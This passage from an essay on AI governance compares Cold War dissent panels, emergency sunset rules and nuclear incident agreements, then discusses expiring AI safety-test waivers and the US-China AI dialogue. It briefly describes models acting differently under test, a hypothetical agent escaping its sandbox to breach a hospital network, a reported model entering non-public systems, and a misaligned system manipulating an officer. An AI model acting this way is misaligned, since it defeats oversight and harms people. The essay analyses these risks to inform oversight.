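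Pipes later defended the exercise by arguing that CIA analysts had assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, even though Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win one. That criticism had some merit. A Senate committee that reviewed the episode in 1978 objected mainly to the choice of members, who represented only one segment of opinion.

The panel also left American forces out of its report, apart from a few comparisons, although some of the people who built American nuclear weapons had urgent doubts about them at the time. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, warned the government that some bombs on aircraft kept ready for takeoff might not be safe in an accident such as a fire. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes how repairs and replacements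 took more than 15 years, and how one suspect type of missile stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

Fowler's warning was about self-inflicted risk in the strict sense, since a bomber can catch fire without any enemy action. Within two years, officials gave critics who thought the Soviets were underrated three panels and access to classified information. The comparison is a little unfair, because Team B only had to write reports, while acting on Fowler's letter meant spending money and taking weapons out of service. Still, it shows that a government can welcome dissent about a rival and be slow to act on dissent about its own program.

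A review of this kind for AI would therefore need a broader question. Its members could ask whether the rival is more *or less* dangerous than officials believe, and how much danger the country's own response adds. These two parts need different experts, because a specialist on the Chinese military can judge the first but may know nothing about why a model behaves well only during tests.

### Emergencies that don't end

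Dissenters depend on someone listening, but a sunset clause takes effect without anyone acting. It makes a law or power lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

Congress tried something similar with presidential emergencies. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 legal provisions gave presidents extra powers in an emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each new emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it.

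Presidents have found renewal easy. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have renewed it for more than four decades. By the mid-2020s more than 40 emergencies were in force. For most of the law's history, Congress ignored the six-month reviews.

The reason is partly a court decision. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case that wasn't about emergencies, that such votes were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden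 signed that resolution and was about to let the emergency expire anyway.

Long-running emergencies aren't always abuses. Most of those on the list are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, and many have broad support. The record shows only that a yearly deadline does little to end an emergency when the official who wants the power also decides whether to renew it.

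### Ackerman's rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in his 2004 article *The Emergency Constitution*, written with terrorist attacks in mind. A president could act alone for a week or two. After that, keeping the emergency in force would take a simple majority of the legislature for about two months, then 60% for the next two, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. He would also give opposition parties control of the committees that oversee the emergency, so that its most likely critics see the secret evidence.

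Ackerman's scheme shifts the burden of persuasion from an emergency's opponents to its supporters. Under current American law, a president who vetoes a resolution to end an emergency needs only 34 of 100 senators to keep it in force. In the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could end one. The border emergency would have failed at the scheme's first vote if senators had voted as they did in 2019.

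Ackerman's rule would be weakest when fear is widely shared. In October 2001 the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance, passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House with 84% in favor, enough to clear even the 80% stage. The rule could also end a measure that a country still needs. A race over AI may last for many years, and a fifth of the legislature could then withhold its votes until it won concessions on something unrelated.

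Governments can also bypass a strict rule. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version of Ackerman's idea, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority and later ones need 60%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used a separate disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency, and a minister renewed the measures monthly for about two years without those votes.

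The Patriot Act gives better evidence that expiry dates can work. Congress had set expiry dates for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That provision was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress renewed it only after banning bulk collection. The deadline mattered because legislators had learned something new since the last vote. But Congress had made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in 2006, seven years before Snowden's disclosures.

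### A proposal for AI waivers

These records suggest a tentative rule for AI. Each waiver of a safety requirement would expire on a fixed date unless a new assessment of the home program supported keeping it.

Suppose the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waives a three-day test for an AI agent that selects targets. The waiver would expire after 90 days or when the developers replaced the underlying model, whichever came first. To renew it, the board would need a new written assessment from people who had not asked for the waiver. They would have to describe what the skipped test was meant to find, report any failures or near misses since the waiver began, and estimate how much restoring the test would reduce the danger. Without this assessment, the test would become compulsory again.

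An engineer who worries about an open-ended waiver has to persuade the board to act. Under this rule, the people who want to keep skipping the test have to produce an analysis. After reading it, the board could still decide that the rival is the greater danger and renew the waiver, but it would have accepted the risk instead of discounting it.

Fresh assessments are more likely to expose a problem than copies of an earlier one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a waiver is unsafe and each honest assessment has a 20% chance of revealing this. Four independent assessments in a year would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the assessors copied the first document three times, the chance would stay at 20%, even though the board would have four signatures to reassure it.

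Copying is likely if there are too many waivers. A board with 200 waivers would need about 800 assessments a year, so it might have to reserve the rule for systems that can do serious harm. Expiry also does nothing about damage in the first 90 days, so it suits a continuing practice, such as releasing updates without a test, much better than a single irreversible act. Officials who tire of renewing waivers could also abolish the underlying requirement, much as Congress made most of the Patriot Act's provisions permanent.

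### Returning a rivalry to normal politics

Dissent and expiry dates leave the rivalry as it is. Desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary politics, would change it. In a 2012 article, the political scientist Lene Hansen distinguished four ways in which this happens:

- **Stabilization:** the two sides remain rivals but accept each other as legitimate and lower the tension, as in détente.
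- **Replacement:** another threat takes the place of the first.
- **Rearticulation:** people resolve the grievance that made the issue seem threatening.
- **Silencing:** people stop talking about the issue.

Silencing talk of a Chinese threat would not necessarily make anyone in Washington ask about misalignment, and it might even remove the attention that gets AI bills a hearing. Stabilization is more promising. A president who doesn't expect a three-month delay to be fatal is freer to order a three-month test. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* were also more careful when there was less enmity between them.

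The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

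### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments started again in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). By mid-September he was telling Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks".

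The first dialogue took place that month as part of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Separately, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

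According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. He also expected each country to be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

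Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an interview in which he called this one of the trip's main achievements. The article doesn't mention the incident channel. At the same summit Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

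This is a modest form of stabilization. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. An administration can evidently present China as a threat and still discuss shared hazards with it. It is not yet clear how much the discussion will cover failures in American systems.

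### Whether incident reports would expose hazards at home

Suppose an AI agent at the national laboratory escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in the neighboring country. Before the government can send an alert, the laboratory has to tell it about the break-in, someone has to decide how serious it was, and an official has to sign a message describing it. A duty to inform the rival could create a record at home that nobody would otherwise have made. Preparing that record might also reveal further problems, as Anthropic's preparation for METR's review did.

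The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short, standardized messages around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) argues that designing similar messages for AI could force governments to work out technical and organizational questions they have so far avoided.

But she points out that the nuclear centers report on weapons their own governments control, whereas AI companies hold most of the information about their models. Some recent hacking incidents became public only because the companies reported them. An American official can't warn Beijing about a failure that a company has kept to itself, so the channel needs a law that requires companies to report failures. Al-Sayed worries that talks between states could also draw attention away from the developers responsible for the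 failures.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Because of that threshold, the United States would not have had to tell Moscow about a fire that scattered plutonium over an American town, which would have threatened only Americans. Each side also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental use, "as it deems necessary". Three years later, Fowler was still warning about American bombs.

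The rules that followed the Chernobyl accident have a similar limit. Soviet officials said nothing in public for almost three days in April 1986, until after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border, but reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

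If the American and Chinese governments report only incidents that harm each other, many failures at home will never reach the channel. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records about individuals. Neither China nor the United States was the victim, but the failure could matter to both. A reporting threshold based on who was hurt might miss this case, but one based on what the model did, such as acting outside its authorized environment, would cover it.

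Governments could also keep the reports secret at home. Nothing announced so far rules out the odd result that Chinese officials learn about an American failure while Congress and the American public do not. Sending each alert to a domestic oversight body at the same time would be a simple remedy.

### Bluffing, espionage and unverifiable promises

The most obvious objection is that a rival can act in bad faith. A government could use safety talks to persuade the other side to slow down while it caught up, much as the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. It could also attack a power grid on purpose, then use an incident channel to apologize and blame a misbehaving model.

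A false apology would be risky to repeat, since a series of accidents that all helped one side would soon look suspicious. Reporting one's own failure is also embarrassing, which makes the report more believable than a boast. But the receiving government would need enough technical detail to check the story, and asking for it creates a risk of espionage.

A useful report might describe how a model escaped, which safeguard failed and how long the operators took to notice. These details would help engineers prevent the same failure, but they would also help a spy look for others. Test methods have the same problem, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains some knowledge of how to attack one. According to EconoTimes, the Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. That seems sensible, though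 such information may also be the least useful.

The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is especially hard to check. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer spent ten minutes or one second approving a target. Bessent first described the agreement as covering any military decision that AI makes, and then as covering major military operations. Even perfect compliance wouldn't prevent all harm from misalignment, because a misaligned system can persuade an officer to approve a bad target.

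Promises about incidents are a little easier to check than promises about intentions. The victim of a break-in may detect it independently, as Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident, and will then know whether the other government kept its promise. Outsiders have no such evidence of failures that stay inside a laboratory, but those are the failures other developers could learn from before anyone is hurt.

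Some critics think the United States could restrain its own program without relying on Chinese promises. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the argument that any slowdown would hand the race to China a "self-serving con". He is on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails. Hyams notes that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and improve partly by training on the outputs of American models. He infers that they would probably slow down if American companies did. This may be too optimistic, because Chinese models are already close behind and Chinese companies also do original research.

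If Hyams is right, Washington needs the talks less than it seems to. If he is wrong, the channel matters more but is also more tempting to abuse. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle who runs the channel and what counts as a serious incident.
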